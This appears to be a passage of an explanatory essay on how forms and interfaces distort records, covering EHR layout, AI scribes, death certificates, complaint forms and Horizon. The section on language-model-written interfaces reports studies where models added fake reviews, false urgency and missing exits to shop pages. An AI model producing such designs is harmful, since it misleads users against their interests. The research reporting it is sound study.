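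The hospital first blamed the layout of its electronic record. Its statement, which appears in Healthcare Innovation's *EHR Issues Become Part of Ebola Story in Texas*, said that nurses and doctors used separate parts of the record. The travel question was in the nurses' part because its designers had intended it for flu vaccinations, and the answer did not automatically appear on the doctor's usual screens.

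On 3 October the hospital withdrew this account. It said that the software had no such flaw and that the travel history had been available to the whole team, including in the doctor's part of the record. Health Data Management's *Ebola Misdiagnosis by Texas Hospital Leads to EHR Changes* reports that the hospital's spokespeople declined to explain what had changed. The Texas Tribune's *Dallas Hospital Apologizes for "Mistakes" in Ebola Care* (2014) reports that, in the revised account, everyone who treated Duncan in the emergency room knew he had recently been in Africa.

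The doctor, Joseph Howard Meier, contradicted this in an interview with the *Dallas Morning News*. He had not seen the travel note and said that it "was not easily visible" in his standard workflow. Silverstein (2014) quotes the interview at length in *EHRs and Ebola in Texas Health*, a blog post highly critical of electronic records. In 2015 an independent panel supported much of the hospital's first explanation. According to Health Data Management's *EHR Challenges at Texas Hospital Led to 2014 Ebola Misdiagnosis* (2015), the panel found that a doctor had to look beyond the standard assessment screen to find the travel history, which was in the flu screening section. No alert drew attention to it. The software did prompt the nurse to tell a doctor in person, but this did not happen.

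The misdiagnosis has other possible explanations. Meier also missed a temperature of 103°F in the chart, half an hour before Duncan left. Hospital officials told Congress that he had repeatedly opened the parts of the record that contained the travel note, but they could not tell what he had read. Meier said the note would have prompted him to contact the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that he would still have considered Ebola unlikely because Duncan denied contact with anyone sick. Healthcare IT News' *Expert panel on what went wrong at THR* also quotes the panel's wider concerns about the quality of Duncan's first evaluation.

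The case shows that recording a true answer in the right field does not by itself protect anyone. Eight weeks earlier, the hospital's parent company had reminded its emergency managers that the record included a travel question for every patient. Staff answered that question for Duncan, so an auditor who checked only for an answer would have passed his record.

It cannot prove that the layout caused the misdiagnosis, or that a different layout would have prevented it. The later redesign doesn't settle this either, because a sensible hospital would have made the changes whether or not the old screen was to blame. Varga (2014), in *Testimony of Dr. Daniel Varga*, told Congress that the company had moved and retitled the screening questions and added a pop-up warning for high-risk patients. The hospital and the doctor also had reputations to protect when they gave their accounts.

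### AI scribes

An *AI scribe* records and transcribes the conversation between clinician and patient, then drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. Unlike a template, the scribe writes new text for each visit, but the company that sells it or whoever writes the model's instructions usually still decides which headings the note should have. *SOAP* is a common arrangement, with sections for the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the assessment and the plan.

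*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that the wording of a model's instructions strongly affected the quality and format of the notes. Different models also produced different notes from the same instructions. A hospital that changes its supplier could therefore change what its notes contain, even if it keeps the same headings.

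The model also has to decide what to leave out. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that this requires clinical judgment, unlike transcription, and that a fluent draft can omit something that would change the patient's treatment. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products for primary care. All six omitted something, and three made errors in the SOAP structure. The researchers still rated the notes from three of the products "excellent".

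A template can insert an examination that nobody performed, while a scribe that works from sound can miss one that the doctor performed without speaking. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) therefore advises clinicians to say important information aloud. It also warns that a draft may keep a statement that somebody later corrected. For example, if a patient says they take a tablet every day and then remembers that they stopped last month, the note may still list the tablet.

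Studies of emergency departments have produced mixed results. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes Morey and colleagues' comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 visits. The AI scribe's notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children, and doctors wrote more of the text themselves when they used it. Another study found that notes became shorter with an AI scribe, which could mean less padding or more omissions.

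Clinicians notice some errors in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) analysed drafts from 200 visits and found that clinicians mostly corrected clinical facts. Orders for tests and procedures were edited most often, at 40.0%, followed by symptoms at 30.3% and prescriptions at 27.3%. Changes of style came to only 7.2%. Clinicians also added details from their specialty and indicated how certain they were of a diagnosis. This is evidence that clinicians do not simply sign whatever the software drafts, although a study of edits cannot count the errors they missed.

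Asking clinicians to rate the drafts has a similar weakness. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for omissions, wrongly included material, invented content and bias. A doctor who has forgotten a patient's passing remark about trouble at home will not notice that the draft leaves it out. Berdahl and colleagues had other people check the note against a recording, which would catch this omission.

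Weiner and colleagues suggest that software listening to a visit could pick up concerns that patients only hint at, which clinicians often left out of the Veterans Affairs notes. Whether an AI scribe records these concerns depends partly on its instructions. If it is told to record only symptoms, findings, diagnosis and plan, it may leave out a patient's trouble at home. An agent that chose its own headings for each visit could include it, but the notes would then be harder to compare.

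## Public records and complaints that changed with the form

An invented finding in a medical note mostly affects one patient. Changing a form that thousands of people fill in can move a national total, and readers may think that what it counts has changed. After American states added a question to their death certificates, recorded deaths from pregnancy rose. Facebook kept a legally required complaint form separate from the posts it covered, and received hardly any complaints. After the British Post Office removed one of the answers its branches could give, disputes disappeared from their accounts. People designed all three forms, and each result has more than one possible explanation.

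### A new question on death certificates

The World Health Organization defines a *maternal death* as one during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause other than an accident that the pregnancy produced or worsened. The maternal mortality rate is the number of such deaths per 100,000 live births. To calculate it, officials have to know that a woman had been pregnant, and American doctors often failed to mention this on death certificates. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, earlier studies found that relying on the causes of death written on certificates missed as many as half of all maternal deaths. Ahmed, Cresswell and Say (2023), in *Incompleteness and misclassification of maternal death recording*, pooled 20 studies from around the world and estimated that official systems undercounted maternal deaths by 39%.

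In 2003 the US standard death certificate gained a question about pregnancy. The National Center for Health Statistics lists five possible answers: the woman was pregnant when she died, a pregnancy had ended in the previous 42 days, one had ended earlier than that but less than a year before her death, she had not been pregnant in the past year, or the person certifying the death does not know.

US states added a pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates at different times between 2003 and 2017, so their maternal mortality figures were no longer comparable. The National Center for Health Statistics therefore stopped publishing an official national rate after 2007.

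MacDorman, Thoma and Declercq (2020) explain in *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* that the coding rules relied on the certificate's pregnancy checkbox. If the box indicated a pregnancy within the past year, any natural death was classified as maternal, or as "late maternal" if it occurred more than 42 days after the pregnancy ended. This applied even if the illness was unrelated to the pregnancy, so a death from lung cancer could be classified as maternal because someone ticked the wrong box.

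Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, used the staggered dates to compare rates just before and just after each state added the checkbox. The checkbox raised the recorded rate by an average of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births. They estimated that the national rate would have gone from 10.3 in 1999 to 12.8 in 2017 if no state had used the checkbox, and from 21.2 to 23.5 if every state had used it throughout. After they adjusted for age, race and state, neither series showed a significant trend.

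A simpler comparison counts deaths from the same certificates with and without the checkbox. In *Evaluation of the pregnancy status checkbox on the identification of maternal deaths*, Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño (2020) counted 1,527 maternal deaths in 2015 and 2016 when they used the box, and 498 when they ignored it. Without the box, the rate in both years was 8.7, almost the same as the 8.9 recorded in 2002. The difference was greatest for women aged 40 to 54, with 37 deaths counted without the box and 523 with it. This comparison may overstate the box's effect because, as Rossen and colleagues point out, a doctor who has ticked it may no longer mention the pregnancy in the written cause of death.

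Around the time the form changed, many states also introduced electronic registration or began checking deaths against birth records, and the national agency took over all the coding in 2011. Rossen and colleagues tested for the influence of such changes by looking at deaths from injuries, suicide, homicide, overdose and unknown causes. When the box was added, these fell by 0.53 percentage points as a share of deaths among women aged 15 to 44, but rose by 0.21 points among girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, whose coding the box did not affect. General changes in record-keeping would not easily produce that contrast, which suggests that the box moved a few deaths from these causes into the maternal total.

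Estimates still differ on how much the pregnancy checkbox contributed to the rise in recorded maternal deaths. Rossen and colleagues cite one study that attributes 90% of an earlier increase to the box and another, covering 36 states, that attributes 31% to the new certificate. ACDIS's *Pregnancy checkbox on death certificates changed rate of maternal deaths, data shows* summarises a more recent analysis that associates the box with 6.78 extra deaths per 100,000 births, compared with an earlier estimate of 9.6.

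### Better counting or wrong answers

A higher count could mean that the box was helping officials find deaths they used to miss, as intended. Rossen and colleagues could not separate these deaths from false positives, so other researchers checked individual records.

Baeva, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Maternal Deaths in Texas Using an Enhanced Method, 2012*, checked all 147 deaths officially coded as maternal in Texas in 2012. They matched the deaths with birth and fetal death certificates, read medical and autopsy records, and contacted some of the people who had certified the deaths. They confirmed only 47 as maternal. They found no evidence of pregnancy for 74 of the women, 11 had died too long after a pregnancy to count, and 15 cases remained unresolved. They also found nine maternal deaths that had not been coded as maternal. The corrected rate was 14.6 per 100,000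 births, compared with 38.4 by the official method.

The layout of the screen may explain many of the Texas errors. The state's electronic system showed the answers in a dropdown list, with "pregnant at the time of death" directly below "not pregnant within the past year". Nearly 76% of the women with no evidence of pregnancy were recorded as pregnant at the time of death. The share of certificates submitted electronically rose from 63% in 2010 to 91% in 2012, so many users were new to the list. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *New Data Refutes Inflated Texas Maternal Mortality Rate* (2018) calls a wrong selection in the electronic system the most likely cause. Baeva and colleagues recommended a separate button for each answer.

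Errors in other states looked different. In *Pregnant?*, Catalano, Davis and colleagues examined 467 deaths from 2016 in Georgia, Louisiana, Michigan and Ohio, where either the box or a matching birth or fetal death certificate indicated a pregnancy in the past year. They confirmed 335 pregnancies and ruled out 97. The most common wrong answer, on 58% of the false positives, was that the woman had been pregnant within 42 days of death. On the standard certificate, this answer begins with the words "Not pregnant". A hurried doctor might have stopped reading there, but that is a guess. Catalano and colleagues consider the cause unclear, and none of these researchers watched anyone complete a certificate.

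False positives also varied with who filled in the form. Physicians certified 39% of the deaths in the four states but 76% of the false positives. Medical examiners, whose job is to investigate deaths, certified 19% of the deaths and 2% of the false positives. Training could explain this gap, and so could the kinds of death each group handles, since false positives were much more common among older women.

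The box also missed 128 of the 335 confirmed pregnancies. In most of these cases the certifier had chosen "unknown", so readers can at least see that the certificate needs checking, which they couldn't if it were marked "not pregnant".

Nearly a third of the positive answers that Catalano and colleagues could check were wrong, even though the form was correct for about 99% of women who had not been pregnant. Both figures can be true because so few of the women who died had been pregnant. Almost 11,000 women of reproductive age died in the four states that year, so a 1% error rate produces roughly 100 false pregnancies, compared with only 207 that the box correctly identified. Someone who tested the form on 100 ordinary cases would probably have seen one mistake and approved it.

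MacDorman and colleagues read the causes that doctors had written on the certificates for 1,691 deaths that officials had coded as maternal in 2016 and 2017. The text supported that coding for only 597. Of the rest, 208 were deaths from cancer. Some of the women whose certificates lacked this support may still have been pregnant, because doctors may have kept their old habit of leaving pregnancy out of the written cause. The researchers also found 18 deaths that officials had coded as non-maternal although the text mentioned a pregnancy.

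### Changing the rule instead of the question

In 2018 the National Center for Health Statistics kept the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates but changed how it used the answers. According to *Maternal Mortality in the United States* (2020), the agency now uses the checkbox only for women and girls aged 10 to 44, instead of 10 to 54. For anyone older, it counts a death as maternal only if the written cause of death mentions a pregnancy. The agency then resumed publishing official maternal mortality statistics, reporting 658 maternal deaths in 2018, a rate of 17.4 per 100,000 live births.

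The new rule removes many errors but creates an odd break at age 45. *Causes contributing to the excess maternal mortality risk for women 35* (MacDorman, Thoma and colleagues, 2021) counted only deaths whose written cause mentioned pregnancy, at every age. The rate was four times as high for women aged 40 to 44 as for women under 35, and 11 times as high for those aged 45 to 54. In the official figures for 2018, the rate for the oldest group was slightly lower than for women aged 40 to 44, although the numbers were small and the difference was not significant. The rule also leaves the box in use for women under 45, who made up just over half of the false positives in the four-state study.

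Officials have also tried to improve the answers. State offices must now verify questionable ones, and the National Center for Health Statistics' *Verification of Pregnancy Checkbox Information* gives certifiers instructions for this. Texas planned a system that would ask certifiers to confirm the pregnancy status before they could submit a record. Such a prompt might catch misclicks, but a compulsory response made no detectable difference in the warfarin trial, which is a reason to test the prompt first. Even after the 2018 changes, sources disagree. *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022* reports that death-certificate statistics give rates more than 50% higher than those from a separate federal surveillance system, in which clinicians review each case.

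### What the checkbox leaves unexplained

Some researchers think the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates has become too convenient an explanation for the rise in recorded deaths. Zajdel, Rodriquez and colleagues (2025), in *Pregnancy-related death rates by county, race, and ethnicity in the US, 2000–2019*, found that deaths related to pregnancy, including those up to a year afterward, rose from 0.8 to 1.7 per 100,000 women aged 15 to 44. They argue that the checkbox cannot explain the whole increase, because half the states had adopted it by 2007 and rates continued to rise for several groups. Rates also rose between 2018 and 2019, when every state had the checkbox.

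The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The other half of the states adopted the box after 2007, so the form alone could have kept raising the national figure, and a one-year rise is little evidence of a trend. A state's errors can also grow after it adopts the box, as they may have done in Texas when more certifiers moved to the electronic list. But a flat national average can hide real changes in both directions. Rossen and colleagues estimated that rates rose for white women and women over 40, and fell for Hispanic women, whether they assumed that every state had the box or that none did.

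Zajdel and colleagues have stronger support for their argument that the box did not create the racial disparities. Under the official codes, Black women in Texas had a maternal death rate 2.8 times that of white women. Among the deaths that Baeva and colleagues confirmed, it was still twice as high, at 27.8 compared with 13.6 per 100,000 births. These rates rest on only 12 and 18 deaths, but national figures for 2018, after the coding change, show a rate for Black women two and a half times that for white women. The form probably exaggerated the disparity in Texas, but dismissing the whole gap as a recording error would be a worse mistake than the exaggeration.

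Brazil had the opposite problem and undercounted maternal deaths. Its death certificates have a similar box for pregnancy and the period after birth, and a tick should automatically lead to a maternal code unless the death had an external cause. In *Maternal Mortality Underreporting in Brazil Due to Coding Errors (2010–2021)*, Pinheiro, Herzog and colleagues (2026) found 3,480 deaths with a tick but no maternal code, in addition to 21,670 official maternal deaths. Including them raised the median maternal mortality rate from 58.2 to 67.5.

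The researchers could not check these deaths against medical records, so some of the ticks may be wrong. Even if a third were wrong, as in the four American states, Brazil would still have left out more than 2,000 maternal deaths. An auditor who looked only at the question would have missed the cause of the error in both countries, because American officials trusted the box too much and Brazilian coders often ignored it.

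### A complaint form away from the posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which applied in full from January 2018, required large social networks to let users complain about posts that broke certain criminal laws, such as the ban on inciting hatred. The complaints procedure had to be easy to recognise and directly accessible. Companies had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and publish figures on complaints every six months. For the first half of 2018, the companies reported very different numbers of complaints.

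| Platform | Where users could make a legal complaint | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | On a separate form, apart from the posts | 886 |
| YouTube | Within the ordinary process for flagging a video | About 215,000 |
| Twitter | Within the ordinary process for reporting a tweet | About 265,000 |

A Facebook user who saw an illegal post would naturally use the report link beside it. Facebook then checked the post against its own rules and did not count the report as a complaint under the Act. To make a complaint that counted, the user had to know about a separate form and find it. YouTube and Twitter let users complain under the Act through their ordinary reporting process.

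In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete report under the Network Enforcement Act. The office considered the form for complaints under the Act too hard to find, and held that Facebook should also have counted complaints about illegal content made through its ordinary reporting tool. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the Act and that the Act was unclear.

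The reports were meant to tell the public how often people in Germany complained about illegal posts, but the public could not use Facebook's total of 886 to judge this. The figure does not mean that Facebook ignored every other report of hateful content, since it could still remove posts under its own rules. Facebook also had a point that the Act was unclear, because it did not specify how many clicks away a form could be or exactly how a company should count a report made under its own rules.

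The comparison between platforms is limited because their users and posts differ, and an organised group can send thousands of complaints about the same few accounts. A one-click option also attracts careless complaints, so Facebook's form may have put off some people with no valid complaint. If that were its main effect, a much larger share of complaints should have succeeded at Facebook than at YouTube or Twitter. Facebook removed or blocked about 21% of the items people reported through the form, compared with 27% at YouTube and 11% at Twitter. This is only a rough check because the companies applied their own standards, but it gives little support to the idea that the form mainly filtered out bad complaints.

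Facebook had far more users in Germany than Twitter, but Twitter received about 300 times as many complaints. Differences between users could explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it. The position of the form is the most plausible main cause, although nobody knows how many complaints Facebook would have received with a different design. A company could measure the effect by showing the legal complaint option beside posts to a random half of its users. EU law now requires platforms to make such reporting mechanisms easy to access, but this test would still show how much the remaining design differences matter.

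### An answer taken away

Sub-postmasters, who ran Post Office branches under contract, could once put a disputed shortfall in their Horizon accounts into a local suspense account, which held sums not yet explained. The branch could then keep trading without paying the shortfall while people looked for the error. In 2005 the Post Office removed this option for disputed cash shortfalls as part of a change to branch accounting.

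After that, a sub-postmaster who did not accept the figure could only select "Settle Centrally", which many understood as accepting the debt, and separately phone a helpline to dispute it. This became important in the litigation that led to the judgments in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), because the Post Office relied on accounts that sub-postmasters had submitted through a system with no button for disagreement.

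The Post Office argued that its earlier policy had been little different. This argument has some force, because the suspense account postponed a decision about the money without cancelling the debt. Sub-postmasters' contracts already made them responsible for losses they caused through negligence, carelessness or error, and required them to cover those losses without delay.

The case of Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, supports the Post Office on this point. His shortfalls arose in early 2004, while the older menu was still in use, and he repeatedly called the helpline about them, but the Post Office sued him anyway. In 2007 the High Court found against him, relying partly on the accounts he had signed, and he became liable for legal costs of about £321,000.

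The record could change a great deal while the policy on who owed the money stayed much the same. An amount in suspense was visibly unresolved, and anyone reading the accounts could ask about it. Once it was settled centrally, a reader needed a second source to learn that it was disputed. The earlier arrangement also let sub-postmasters balance the books without appearing to agree that they owed the money.

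The lack of a dispute button was only one cause of the harm that followed, and adding one would not have repaired Horizon or made investigators believe sub-postmasters. Horizon produced false shortfalls, and in the second of the 2019 judgments Mr Justice Fraser found that its older version was "not remotely robust". The Post Office also chose to prosecute people based on Horizon's data, and had begun to do so before 2005.

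Recording disputed shortfalls might have made the pattern easier to see. Many sub-postmasters later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having such problems. A monthly total of disputed shortfalls for each branch would have made this claim hard to maintain. But the Post Office already had records of calls to the helpline, and these did not lead it to stop. Giving people a way to disagree helps only if somebody with authority reads their answers and is willing to act on them.

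The "Review or Dispute" option, announced in Okafor's 2021 slides, later let people record disagreement on screen again. If recorded disputes rose afterwards, the Post Office, like the American statisticians, would have difficulty telling whether the increase came from new errors or from people now being able to report old ones.

The earlier Horizon accounts are harder to correct than the death certificates. Hoyert and colleagues could recount maternal deaths without the checkbox because the certificates still listed the written causes, and Baeva and colleagues could look for missing cases among birth certificates. Facebook could be compared with at least two other platforms. But if a sub-postmaster settled a doubtful shortfall centrally and never rang the helpline, their memory may be the only remaining evidence of the disagreement.

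## Tests of interfaces written by language models

A *deceptive design*, also called a dark pattern, is an interface that steers people against their own interests. A shop might show a countdown for an offer that never ends, or tick the newsletter box in advance. Most tests of whether language models produce such designs have used online shops. Nobody asked the models to mislead customers, although some instructions included a request for more sales.

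### A shoe shop built with ChatGPT

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people build web pages for an invented shoe company with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Half made a product catalogue, and half made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked for two revisions that would sell more of the company's own shoe or attract more subscribers. The researchers discarded sessions in which people named a design element such as a button, told ChatGPT how to change one, or used words like "force".

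In 14 of the 20 sessions, the first version had no deceptive designs. By the third version, every page had at least one, and the average was five. ChatGPT added discounts, limited-time offers and fake customer reviews, and explained them in marketing terms. It gave a caution in only one reply, where it said a pre-ticked box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". Seventeen participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four raised moral concerns when the researchers asked.

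Some of these designs were mild, such as putting the company's own shoe first. The company was fictional, so nobody could check whether a discount was real. The study had no group that asked for two revisions without a sales goal, so it is hard to separate the effect of the goal from the effect of revising. When the researchers reused five participants' prompts with two other models, the final pages contained up to six deceptive designs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to two with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini sometimes failed to apply the changes it proposed. All these models are now very old.

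### A larger audit

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, examined 1,296 components, single parts of a shopping page such as a basket or a search panel. Their first study covered 15 kinds of component, four models and three sets of instructions, with six attempts at each combination, or 1,080 components. A second study added 216. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, and newer models have since replaced all four.

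In the first study, 55.8% of the components had at least one deceptive design and 30.6% had two or more. The share with at least one ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini, but it varied far more by type of component. All 72 banners advertising deals had a deceptive design, as did 82% of the components for cancelling a membership. Fewer than 7% of search panels and order-tracking displays had one.

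Four people with backgrounds in interaction design did the coding by hand. They used an existing scheme with five broad strategies, each divided into more specific patterns.

| Strategy | What the interface does | Example from the generated components | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Pushes people towards some choices through its presentation | A form collects email addresses without explaining how the shop will use them | 671 |
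| Forced action | Demands an extra step before people can continue | A sign-up window has no close button | 167 |
| Social engineering | Exploits social pressure or common biases | A cancellation page dwells on the benefits the customer will lose | 149 |
| Sneaking | Hides or delays important information | A product has a high rating but no number of reviews | 37 |
| Obstruction | Makes an action harder than it needs to be | A basket has no way to remove an item | 37 |

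The coders added a pattern to the scheme called "no way back", in which people can go forward but can't undo what they have done. For example, a customer who puts the wrong shoes in the basket can continue to the checkout but can't take them out. A browser's back button often lets people escape, so the coders applied the label only when the model had described the component as a window on top of the page. They found 31 instances, mostly in account creation, sign-in and shopping baskets.

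Some cancellation pages offered only one choice, "Pause Membership", which the coders classed as forced action. A customer who wanted to leave could not say so, and the record would then contain an answer the customer did not mean, as with the Horizon menu.

### How far to trust the coding

Three people coded each component in the first study, and a pattern counted only if at least two of them found it. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. A component can have several patterns, so the calculation has to allow for partial agreement. If one coder records patterns A and B and another records only A, they share one of the two patterns, so the distance between them is one half.

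Alpha averaged 0.82, which is high. But the coders disagreed a good deal in the early rounds, and reached this level after discussing difficult cases and rewriting their definitions. The figure shows that the team learned to apply its own handbook consistently. Another team might classify the same cases differently, and some components remained controversial even among these coders.

Colour is the clearest example. The coders recorded 226 instances of "color psychology", such as a red button that the model said would create urgency. Many shoppers would not consider a red button deceptive. Chen and colleagues had told each model to describe and justify its colours and layout, and to say what made the component appear and what users could do with it. The coders often relied on these explanations, which helped them recognise windows that would block a customer's path. But asking a model to justify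 a colour may also prompt it to give a psychological reason for an ordinary choice. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may explain why they found so much of this pattern when earlier work had not.

Testing components in isolation also makes some faults hard to judge. Many sign-up forms lacked a privacy notice, which the coders counted as hidden information, but a real shop might put the notice elsewhere on the page. The 55.8% therefore includes doubtful faults as well as serious ones. Missing exits were less common, but they are much more clearly faults.

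### Changing the instructions

In the first study, one set of instructions did not mention anyone's interests. Another listed nine business goals, including higher sales, longer visits and fewer abandoned baskets. A third listed seven usability principles, such as clear feedback. For the second study, Chen and colleagues wrote three new sets of instructions and tested them on six kinds of component with two of the models. The table compares the results with the matching components from the first study.

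| Instructions | Deceptive share, all components and models | Deceptive share, six components and two models |
|---|---|---|
| No interests mentioned | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Business goals | 68.3% | Not compared |
| Usability | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive designs | Not tested | 48.6% |
| Avoid six defined kinds of deception | Not tested | 45.8% |
| Respect human values | Not tested | 38.9% |

The business goals raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, well beyond what chance would explain, although none of them mentioned deception. The usability principles lowered it by 5.8 points, which could be due to chance. On the smaller set of components, the share was slightly higher under the usability principles than with no such instructions. One possible reason is that a principle such as "high visibility" can justify a very bright sales banner.

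The best results came from a prompt listing twelve human values, including privacy, informed consent and the user's economic interests, but the differences between the five conditions in the smaller comparison were not statistically significant. All of the improvement over the original instructions came from Gemini, whose deceptive components fell from 22 out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. The list may have worked partly because it included an instruction to disclose how a shop would use personal data, which the shorter prompts left out or only implied. A developer could reasonably try such a prompt, but would have to test it on the model they use.

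### Asking a model to remove the manipulation

Another approach is to have the model write the page and then correct it. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, gave GPT-4o the code of 22 deceptive designs and four fair ones, with the instruction "Make that less manipulative". They fed each answer back to the model until they had ten successive redesigns, and repeated the process five times.

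The third redesign was the best on average. It removed the manipulation completely in 45% of cases and partly in another 24%, but broke the page in 16%. Sometimes the model introduced a new deceptive design, such as when it deleted text that made people feel guilty for refusing but greyed out one of the buttons so that it looked disabled. It also reversed the meaning of a confusing checkbox and removed buttons that people needed. The redesigns often made fair pages worse too, and the third avoided this in only 44% of cases.

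A prompt with twelve additional rules raised the rate of complete removal to 72% and almost never damaged a fair page. These results probably overstate how well the prompt would work on other designs, because Schäfer and colleagues wrote the rules after studying the model's mistakes on the same 26 designs. Only one researcher rated the new results, whereas two had rated the earlier ones.

The test also left out obstruction, forced action and sneaking, because changes to a page's visible code often cannot remove them. For example, a model could add a button labelled "this figure is wrong" to an accounting form, but the button would do nothing unless the system behind the form could record a dispute.

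### Copying the web

The simplest explanation for these designs is that models imitate the pages they learned from. Pandey (2026) makes this argument about AI design systems in general in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*. The web already contained many examples, and *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping websites, describes companies that openly sold deceptive features to shops. One advertised help with creating fake orders under the title "Fake it till you make it". A model trained on such material could reproduce both the designs and the talk of urgency without any aim of its own.

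Chen and colleagues also instructed their models to make each component closely resemble a real shopping website. Because this instruction was part of the baseline, the models probably copied some bad design practices along with the good ones.

The generated components had a different mix of deceptive designs from the human-made sites, but this is only weak evidence against imitation. Social engineering made up 91% of deceptive instances on the human-made sites and 14% in the generated components, while interface interference made up 5.6% and 63%. Simple copying should produce a more similar mix. However, a single component has less room for customer reviews than a full page, and the coders of the generated components could read explanations of the colours. The full pages in the study by Krauß and colleagues had many reviews and limited-time offers, as human-made shops do.

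A design can do harm even if the model only imitated it. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) judge a design by its effects, whatever the designer intended. The reason a model produced the design matters more when choosing a remedy. A model that copies bad examples may improve with better examples or instructions, but if a model had learned to avoid interruptions, removing one deceptive pattern might only lead it to use another.

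Imitation could also give many organisations the same form. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) studied websites that students built with AI tools and found that the designs became much alike, although the grading rewarded originality. Each request produced one finished page, with no alternatives to compare. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) raises the concern that people without design training are encouraged to accept whatever the tool produces by default.

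### Beyond shopping

Tests of non-commercial questions are narrower, and their results are mixed. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper about an AI interviewer, checked for leading questions, which steer a person's answer by adding ideas or assumptions. The automated check gave its lowest score to only two of SparkMe's questions and three of another system's. This is encouraging and fits the imitation explanation, since research interviews are supposed to avoid leading questions. However, the grader was also a language model, and it judged only the questions the interviewer asked, so it could not detect an important subject the interviewer never raised.

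Quiz questions come closer to the problem of the missing answer. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions a model wrote for data science courses did not meet the researchers' objectives. Some lists of options lacked the correct answer, and others contained duplicates. These were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to sell something, and newer models may make fewer. A teacher who knows the subject can spot them, but when an agent asks a shopkeeper about a shortfall, both the agent and the person who later reads the record may lack the correct answer.

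Research on surveys has concentrated on tasks other than design. *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement* (2025) tested two older models' feedback on 262 existing questions. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) lets a model write follow-up questions and says human oversight is essential to check that they are appropriate. There appears to be no comparable audit of AI-written benefit applications or incident reports.

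In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a research proposal from June 2026, Lin plans to audit 600 designs from newer tools, including Cursor and v0. The requests would range from neutral to openly manipulative. Lin would score each deceptive design for severity, counting sneaking an item into a basket five times as much as a message that makes people feel guilty. The proposal has no results yet, and most of its example requests concern subscriptions.

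### From shops to approval prompts

An approval prompt may have only one sentence and two buttons, which leaves little room for the colours and layouts behind most of the coded instances of deceptive design. Forced action and obstruction, which made up about a fifth of the instances, are more relevant because even a plain text menu can lack an exit. The prompt's purpose probably matters too. A progress report resembles order tracking, where deceptive designs were rare. A prompt that lets the owner stop an agent is more like cancelling a membership, except that the agent does not lose a customer when it stops.

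An agent that designs forms might, however, be told to finish more tasks or interrupt people less often. The effect of the business goals is the best reason to take the shopping results seriously here, because a company could give its agent such a target without considering how it would affect the forms. Whether such a target would have a similar effect is still a guess.

Chen and colleagues also did not watch anyone use the components, so they could not tell how many people the designs would mislead. The effect probably differs a good deal between patterns. Most people might ignore a red button, but a missing "remove" button affects everyone who needs one.

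In the missing experiment, researchers would ask current models to write approval prompts and incident reports for situations whose facts the researchers know, such as a £400 sale entered twice. They would give only some models a target for fewer interruptions, and would have some write about their own actions and others about a different program's. They would then randomly assign these forms, along with forms written by people, to overseers, and measure how often the overseers recorded the true facts and stopped a harmful action. If models left out more ways to object when the form concerned their own actions, imitation of common web pages would not fully explain the omissions.

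## AI systems that already write questions and categories

Besides shopping pages, models in several products write the questions that users must answer while an agent works. Companies and governments also use models to invent the categories that staff rely on to read thousands of messages. The makers' documentation is fairly precise about what these forms can contain, but has little on how people respond to them.

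### A question in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol, the *client* is the application a person uses, and a *server* is a program that supplies it with data or functions, such as an accounting package. A server that needs something only the person knows can send an elicitation request. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* specification of 28 July 2026, a request for a form contains a message and a schema. The client displays the schema as a form, then repeats its original request to the server with the person's response attached. The question to the shopkeeper about the missing £400 could look like this:

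```json
{
  "message": "The till is £400 short. How will you cover it?",
  "requestedSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "method": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["Cash", "Bank transfer", "Next month's drawings"],
        "default": "Cash"
      }
    },
    "required": ["method"]
  }
}
```

The list after "enum" contains the permitted answers. A client that supports defaults should pre-fill "Cash", and the "required" line makes an answer mandatory. If the shopkeeper submits the form, the server receives the action "accept" and the chosen value.

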